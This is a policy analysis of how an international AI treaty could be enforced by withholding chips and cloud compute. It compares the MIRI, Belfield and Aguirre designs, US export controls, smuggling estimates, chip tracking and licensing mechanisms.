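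To pass, a state would have to track its own chips and regulate its developers. The developers might have to notify the government before their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The agreement sets no fixed cap on training, and the agency would promote AI as well as monitor it. A state that failed, either because it had never taken part or because it had fallen short after joining, would lose its supply of new chips. The members could reassess it once it complied.

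Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls in four phases. Governments would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then add custody records and random audits, and later require security features on the chips. The controls would become outcasting only in the last phase, when governments would withhold chips from states outside the agency.

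### Non-signatories

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a simpler test. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and create an agency to oversee large AI computations, with limits such as 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model. Signatories would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-signatories and could receive technical support in managing their own AI systems. An excluded state would regain access by joining, so the export restriction deters states from staying out but doesn't punish a signatory that breaks the limit.

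The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted two agreements article by article. Both would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

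Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and do not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP. Developers must report runs between these limits before starting them. In the US–China draft, inspectors from both countries must also approve each of these runs in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized project in any member state. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would prohibit repeating that run.

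Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, where the ban begins. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore train small models without supervision, but training a banned model would be impractical.

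Article VI of both drafts covers trade. Members may normally sell AI chips to one another, and the treaty body tracks each sale. Sales to outsiders face a "presumption of denial", meaning the treaty body would refuse them unless there was a good reason for an exception. The rule for chip-making equipment is stricter, and even sales between members have no presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues explain that chips usually last only a few years, but a country that built its own chip industry as a member could keep making chips for many years after it left.

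Article VI also reaches well beyond AI. Members may not sell outsiders ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or newer technology unless the treaty body authorises and tracks the sale. Manufacturers have used that technology since the early 2010s, and the rule covers chips for phones and cars. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate are about 1 in 400,000 chips. The broader rule gives outsiders a stronger reason to join, but it could harm people in countries with no interest in training large models.

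Outsiders could still rent chips located in member states, where inspectors would check what the chips were used for. The notes to the US–China draft add that members could later, if necessary, bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely, but the articles themselves impose neither ban.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, which is why outsiders matter so much to the plan.

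### Members in breach

MIRI's drafts are much less definite about what happens to violators. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused member must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the executive council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. It may then order extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

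Neither draft automatically cuts off a violator's chip supply. The treaty body could refuse individual shipments, because approval is presumed but not guaranteed, and the council could call on members to stop selling. But the dispute article doesn't require either step or specify what a member must do to have the sanctions lifted, which is a serious omission for a design that relies on exclusion.

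The drafts also differ on who decides. The US–China draft starts with a council of those two states, and both must agree on every decision of this kind. It makes no exception for cases against a council member, so either state could block a finding against itself. The council in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has 15 members and decides such cases by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto. A ruling against the United States or China is therefore possible, which gives both a reason not to join.

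A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to let the treaty body remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The NPT has no such rule, and North Korea kept what it had imported. The rule would in principle prevent a state from stockpiling chips as a member and then withdrawing, but a government that had decided to build a banned model might refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the North Korean example and list stronger safeguards that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or members could place important data centres in third countries.

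### Where exclusion ends and force begins

Article XII of both drafts allows "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Any member may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, members must try milder measures first, including trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

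The definitions broaden this power, because both drafts assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-party could therefore be attacked for training a model slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3. A member doesn't need the council's permission to attack, as the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the United States or China blocked a ruling under the US–China draft, the other members could still act on their own.

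This makes MIRI's design a mix of outcasting and physical force, because a missile strike can physically stop a project that an embargo would only make more expensive. Even Article I goes beyond outcasting. It allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, so enforcing it could mean seizing chips that an outsider already had or had made itself.

Force also changes what membership offers. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to make and own chips without a "protective response" as a positive incentive to join. Members therefore benefit partly by gaining protection from a threat made by the other members. If a state joined or complied, it would be hard to tell whether it feared losing chips or being bombed. Pape doubted many reported successes of economic sanctions because of the same problem.

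MIRI includes force because it believes one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so deterring most states would not be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty limit the use of force. An attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, must not aim at regime change or annexation, and must stop when the danger has passed. The attacker must also publicly state its conditions for stopping. This gives the target a clearer way to end an attack than a sanctioned member has to regain its chips under the dispute article.

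### The designs compared

Hathaway and Shapiro's five choices describe responses to a breach, so they only loosely fit penalties on non-parties. The table lists MIRI's trade rules separately from its measures against violators. It leaves out the use of force because force is not a form of exclusion.

| Design | Aimed at | Exclusion is | Ruling first? | Benefit withheld | Matched to the harm? | Who excludes |
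|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager's certification | Any uncertified state | Optional, unless certification requires it | Yes | Different kind | No | All certified states |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Any state not found compliant | Mandatory | Yes | Different kind | No | All members |
| Aguirre's treaty | Non-signatories | Mandatory | No | Different kind | No | All signatories |
| MIRI's chip trade rules | Non-parties | Mandatory, with exceptions | No | Different kind | No | All members |
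| MIRI's sanctions | Members in breach | Optional | Yes | Different kind | Not required | Members that choose to respond |

Only the designs by Trager and Belfield apply the same penalty to states that stay out and members that violate the agreement. MIRI's drafts, like the Montreal Protocol, treat outsiders more strictly than violators. This imbalance would matter more for AI because the two countries most able to break a US–China agreement would both be members, and a rule against outsiders would not restrain either.

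In every design, fewer states matter to exclusion than the "who excludes" entry suggests, because most members have no advanced chips to sell. Belfield says his agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Taiwan would be a particular problem for a treaty led by China, which claims the island as its territory. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but if it could not join, Article VI would treat it as an outsider, and members would normally refuse to sell it the equipment it needs to make them. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

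### Objections and replies

Belfield discusses three objections to his plan, one of which is that withholding chips encourages smuggling and leads excluded states to build their own chip industries. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that in 2024 most assessments found little smuggling and put self-sufficiency years or decades away. The evidence for much of this reply may have changed since then.

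Belfield also expects complaints that the agreement would, like the NPT, divide the world into states that are allowed a powerful technology and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many AI chips, might resent having to pass an inspection first. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned similarly about AI in general, saying it could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation. Belfield doesn't answer this objection directly, but he notes that export controls already affect the whole world and are unlikely to disappear.

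His reply to the objection that the agreement would antagonise China is stronger. Present controls deny China advanced chips whatever it does, whereas his agreement would let it regain access by proving its compliance. But he also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The promise to supply any state that proves its compliance would do little for China if the members didn't let it try.

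Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile chips, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. Scher and colleagues at MIRI insist on finding the chips that suppliers have already delivered, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, even if new ones soon outnumber them. Both can be right, since the two plans have different aims. Old chips may not keep a country at the forefront of AI, but enough of them could still carry out a training run above a fixed limit.

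Fixed limits also weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. MIRI's US–China draft cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a state that needed 8,100 chips to build a particular model in a given time would need only 100 four years later. Both drafts therefore also ban research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but consider it necessary, since an agreement that controlled only chips would require monitoring ever smaller clusters.

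Other critics might say the plan isn't strict enough. Members would keep their chips, so one could break the agreement and train a dangerous model before the others could respond. Dismantling the chips and factories might delay such an attempt by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the greater risk so that people can go on using existing AI, and trust that inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement will be enough. They also concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and propose starting with smaller steps.

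One objection is that tracking AI chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. The proposal's supporters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. This reply works only if superintelligence is likely without the agreement, so a reader who doubts that would have less reason to accept the surveillance.

ControlAI, a campaign group, has published a related plan called *A Narrow Path*, which begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. Its penalties fall largely on companies. Independent national regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve a developer. A red-team exercise on how the plan could fail in China found that regulators there cannot easily be independent of the ruling party. It recommends asking for technical competence and outside verification instead of independence,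 as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside national agencies.

The exercise also found that the plan addresses the risk of a government abandoning the treaty only in its second phase, after the treaty is in place. The exercise suggests including incentives from the start, with trade restrictions for states that stay out or defect, and access to chips, markets and safety-tested models for those that comply. These incentives would add outcasting between states to a plan that mainly punishes companies.

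Cutting off a whole country's chips might still miss the people responsible for a breach. When China tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in some provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. Local officials could shield a successful AI developer in the same way. The penalty would then punish a central government that might not have known about the violation. But it would also give that government a reason to send its own inspectors, which is how China's central government eventually dealt with the false pollution figures.

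## Can access to advanced chips be made conditional on compliance?

Most of the proposed agreements withhold chips because few companies make them or the lithography machines and memory needed to produce them. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found no alternative supplier of comparable scale.

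They conclude that members of an agreement could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They don't expect anyone to build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not whether the governments concerned would agree.

### New chips and old chips

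An embargo stops new deliveries but leaves a state with the chips it already has. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's leading clusters grow at the same rate, a state whose best cluster is at the frontier when the embargo begins will have 40 percent of the frontier's computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three.

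A fixed limit on training is different, because the old chips can do as much work as before. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. The table shows how long clusters of three sizes would take to reach different limits.

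| Chips in the cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A chip embargo could do a lot to enforce Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a state with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed it, and many of the chips would have failed by then. The same state could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

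Old chips fail too slowly for waiting to solve this. If a tenth of them fail each year, 1,000 chips become 590 after five years, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 49 days instead of 29. But if training methods improve at the rate MIRI cites, a developer would by then need only 1/243 as much computing to reach the same capability.

An embargo therefore weakens a state's position relative to other developers, but it can't by itself hold that state to a fixed training limit. To enforce such a limit, the other members would also have to find the chips the state already owns and control how it uses them.

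### Four years of American controls

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, for its own strategic reasons rather than to enforce a treaty. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presents its latest rule as a way to stop others from using sensitive American technology to threaten national security (BIS, 2026). The controls can still show how well a chip embargo works in practice.

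The 2022 rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched its A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections. The US government restricted these chips too in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the ones they had bought. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that would have broken MIRI's limit.

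In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other states under a US arms embargo could not. Most other countries faced limits, but approved data centres could exceed them if they met American security standards. The rule came closer than any other US rule to making chips conditional on the buyer's conduct, but it never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

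The US government continued to attach conditions to individual deals. In May 2025 it agreed to large exports of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with strict security and reporting requirements for selected buyers, as Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes.

Policy towards China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December it approved sales of the much faster H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that these sales would help Chinese developers train leading models in the short term but would not keep them as customers, because China seemed to be continuing its push to make its own chips regardless.

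Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. The sales figures don't show whether American licensing or a lack of Chinese orders did more to end H200 sales.

By late 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The November rule added the five countries named earlier and restricted renting chips to Chinese companies from abroad. It also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

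The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that, under the rule, the Commerce Department may also respond with import restrictions if a third country's government tolerates evasion. Medieval Iceland similarly threatened to outlaw anyone who sheltered an outlaw.

Congress may soon restrict China's access to chips further. By 4 December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track their chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would also give Congress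 a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. If these bills became law, a president who had promised China chips in return for complying with a treaty might find it harder to deliver them.

US chip controls on China show that a major supplier can sustain restrictions on another great power for four years, but they are poor evidence that a supplier can keep a promise to sell chips in return for compliance. Washington tightened and loosened the rules for reasons unrelated to any limit on Chinese training runs, so China could not have secured its supply by observing such a limit.

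### How many chips leak through?

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. On these figures, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

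Later estimates are higher. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip may count as several.) Epoch allowed for undetected cases and estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with 90 percent confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

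The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared smuggling to an iceberg. If half of it is hidden, 300,000 known chips imply a total of 600,000. If 90 percent is hidden, they imply 3 million, well above Epoch's range.

Trade statistics provide a partial check, much as they did for diamonds from the Republic of the Congo. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how customs officials classify goods or record their origin could explain part of it.

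In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of chips insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in fewer controls, and its description is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, under which the documented cases alone would equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

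That comparison also gives a rough idea of how much smuggling added to China's computing power. It implies that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources, so the smuggled chips in Epoch's median estimate would have raised its total by 55 percent. If the frontier grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, that gain equals about six months of growth. Epoch's lowest estimate would equal about three months and its highest about eleven.

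### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but US officials thought it could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it produces for Google. These figures cover different periods, and Chinese output may have grown since 2025, but the gap was large.

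Many of Huawei's chips also had defects, and several developers shared the supply, which left few able to assemble a large cluster. Epoch concluded that this made training frontier models much harder but not impossible. Most Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia's software, so changing suppliers meant rewriting their own code.

Counts of Huawei's chips may also overstate what Chinese factories can do. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, an excluded company can get chips from a supplier that unknowingly makes them for it, as well as through smuggling. Members of an agreement would have to check both who was ordering chips from the factory and who received the finished ones.

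The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to establish than the effect on chip supply. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but mainly because progress now depends less on hardware. Tang and Tran, by contrast, think that Chinese developers were short of computing power and that the H200 would help them. Both views could be right if developers would have trained larger models with more chips but found other ways to improve the ones they had. Nobody can observe what they would have built without the controls, and China differs too much from other countries for a simple comparison.

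An embargo gradually weakens as the excluded state develops substitutes. A state that builds up its own industry, as France did with computers in the 1960s, has less to lose in the next dispute. China might have pursued self-sufficiency without an embargo, but the threat of one is probably strongest against states that have no chip industry to expand.

### Registries and location checks

To enforce a training limit, the members would need to know where the chips are. A registry would list each chip with its owner and location, starting at the factory, and the owner would have to report every sale or move. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry.

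Chips already in use would be the hardest to register. Epoch AI used sales data and other sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a small part of that million could be enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

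The factory's own chip count must also be reliable. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique protects chip production well enough and proposes combining several under neutral third-party verifiers.

A ping-based location check can test whether a chip is where the registry lists it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from the right chip.

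Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET assessed whether five kinds of location check, including video inspections and inventory software, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four requirements. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. They still recommend physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

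An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also considers such checks feasible within about a year but notes that they reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

The industry has been less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it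 in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which supports Foster's account, at least for cooperative customers.

Location reports are harder to trust when a hostile government controls the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that chips probably need better protection against tampering before members could rely on their reports, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could falsify its location. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

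### Inspections and hidden data centres

Physical inspections could answer some of these questions. Scher and Thiergart think they could begin at once, since inspectors need only count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Avellar finds them effective but too expensive for routine use, and suggests reserving them for risky exports or cases where a location check gives an odd result. Remote video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake.

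Surprise also matters in audits. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits as one way to comply. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, and she argues for random visits or very short notice. She has no legal training, but her point is simple, and nuclear inspectors already use short-notice visits.

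Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size that draws around 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that classified satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller facilities look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

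The size of the training limit therefore matters for detection too. A cluster just too small for satellites to detect would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. These times apply only if the owner isn't deliberately concealing the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. A cluster of 100,000 could reach even the higher limit in under ten months.

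Scher and Thiergart add that developers may become able to spread one training run across many small sites, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, since even a small secret project needs people to run it.

### Licences that lapse

A tracking system can show that a chip has moved, but it can't stop the chip from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

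Koopmanschap and Barten list a version called offline licensing in three of the eight proposals they compare. The chip's built-in software lets it run only while it has a valid licence, and the licensing body must keep issuing new ones. This could solve much of the problem of old chips. A violator would own its chips but depend on the other members for permission to run them, much as CFC users depended on fresh supplies. The members could let the licences expire instead of ordering the violator to switch its chips off.

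The length of the licence would limit how much training a violator could do after the members discovered a breach. With 90 days left, 1,000 chips could still complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 100,000 chips would finish less than a third of a 10²⁷ run. Short licences give more protection, but they also leave honest users more exposed to technical faults and to political disputes among the members.

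A milder penalty would limit how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes mechanisms that could restrict the number of AI chips an owner connects. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could still efficiently run models that answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. A violator could then keep running AI services in its hospitals and offices but would lose the ability to train large models.

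None of this is ready to enforce a treaty against a determined state. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about one kind of secure add-on processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions as proposed but not finalised. Their fallback is to put all the chips in monitored buildings and cut the power if necessary. Doing that in a violator's territory would require force or the cooperation of the government being punished.

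Buyers would also have to accept chips that foreigners could disable. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia's location software only estimates where a chip is, using servers that Nvidia runs. A licence that can lapse would give its issuer far more power, and a state that feared misuse would have another reason to make its own chips.

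Joint control might make licences more acceptable, for example if both the United States and China had to agree before a licence could lapse. But either country could then protect itself by refusing, as it could under the voting rules in MIRI's US–China draft. Avellar suggests that export enforcement could test methods that a future AI agreement might use. It could show how accurate location checks are and what they cost, but not whether rivals would trust a system that one of them ran.

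## Can cloud compute and shared models be withdrawn from a violator?

Suppliers can withdraw rented chips and hosted models the same day, but they can't recall chips they have sold. If members of an AI agreement rented computing power to one another instead of selling the hardware, they could cut off a violator without entering its territory or waiting for its chips to fail.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft investigated by reviewing its own business records, without opening the customer's files. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first report. A provider can suspend services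 quickly, but a customer that expects a suspension can move its data out first.

### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies duties like those of banks. A provider would verify each customer's identity, record how much computing the customer used, report the largest jobs to a regulator and suspend customers who broke the rules.

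A provider can estimate the size of a job without seeing the customer's code or data. Suppose its bills show that a customer rented 4,000 H100s for 90 days. Even at the chips' peak speed, the customer can't have performed more than 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bills alone rule out a breach of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap with those chips. At the 40 percent of peak assumed earlier, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

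The provider can also usually tell training from everyday use. In a training run, thousands of chips work at a steady high load for weeks and constantly exchange results. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise these patterns from technical data they already collect. But providers can't tell what data went into a model, or whether its developer ran a required safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Further research might produce "confidential computing" services that let a customer prove these facts without revealing anything else.

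A customer could hide a training run by splitting it among several providers, so that none saw its full size, or by adding artificial activity that looked like ordinary use. Heim and colleagues list such evasion as an unsolved problem. Splitting a run slows it down, because distant sites have to exchange results. Members could also look for split runs by pooling their providers' records.

Google, Microsoft and Alibaba are among the largest cloud companies and also train their own models, so the company that is supposed to report a breach might be the one committing it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of compute, but then someone outside the company would have to check its records.

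### The law on renting chips

Until recently, American law hardly restricted renting out chips. The export-control statute of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip abroad generally receives none of these. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East could still generally rent chips to Chinese companies in July 2026, even though shipping the same chips to China required a licence.

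The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold is about 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

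The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts serving such companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for those chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. The bureau exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

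This threshold would suit higher training caps better than lower ones. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 757 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 38 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so National Law Review reads the rule as not stopping a Chinese company from renting them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, might close this gap. Freshfields describes the bill as covering a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, without requiring the item to be abroad.

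The bill also matters because the rule may lack a legal basis. The bill's sponsors argued in December 2025 that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote use, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate has not. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

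The bureau supported the bill and had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. The bureau now says that since 2023 its rules have barred supplying chips to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. A government that promised to suspend cloud services under a treaty would need clearer powers than these, or a provider could challenge the suspension in court.

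American law does not yet require the broader customer checks that Heim and colleagues describe. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued final rules. A June 2026 bill would let providers report suspicious use voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). California came closer to requiring providers to suspend customers' access. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' work promptly, but the governor vetoed it.

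Other governments rely more on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Indonesia has promised to carry out the American rule, while Singapore is seeking access as a trusted buyer, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu.

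### Intermediaries and false alarms

The customer named in a contract may not be the one using the chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented servers in Indonesia containing about 2,300 Nvidia chips, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. The 32 GB200 systems in the deal have nearly seven times the computing power at which the new rule requires a licence.

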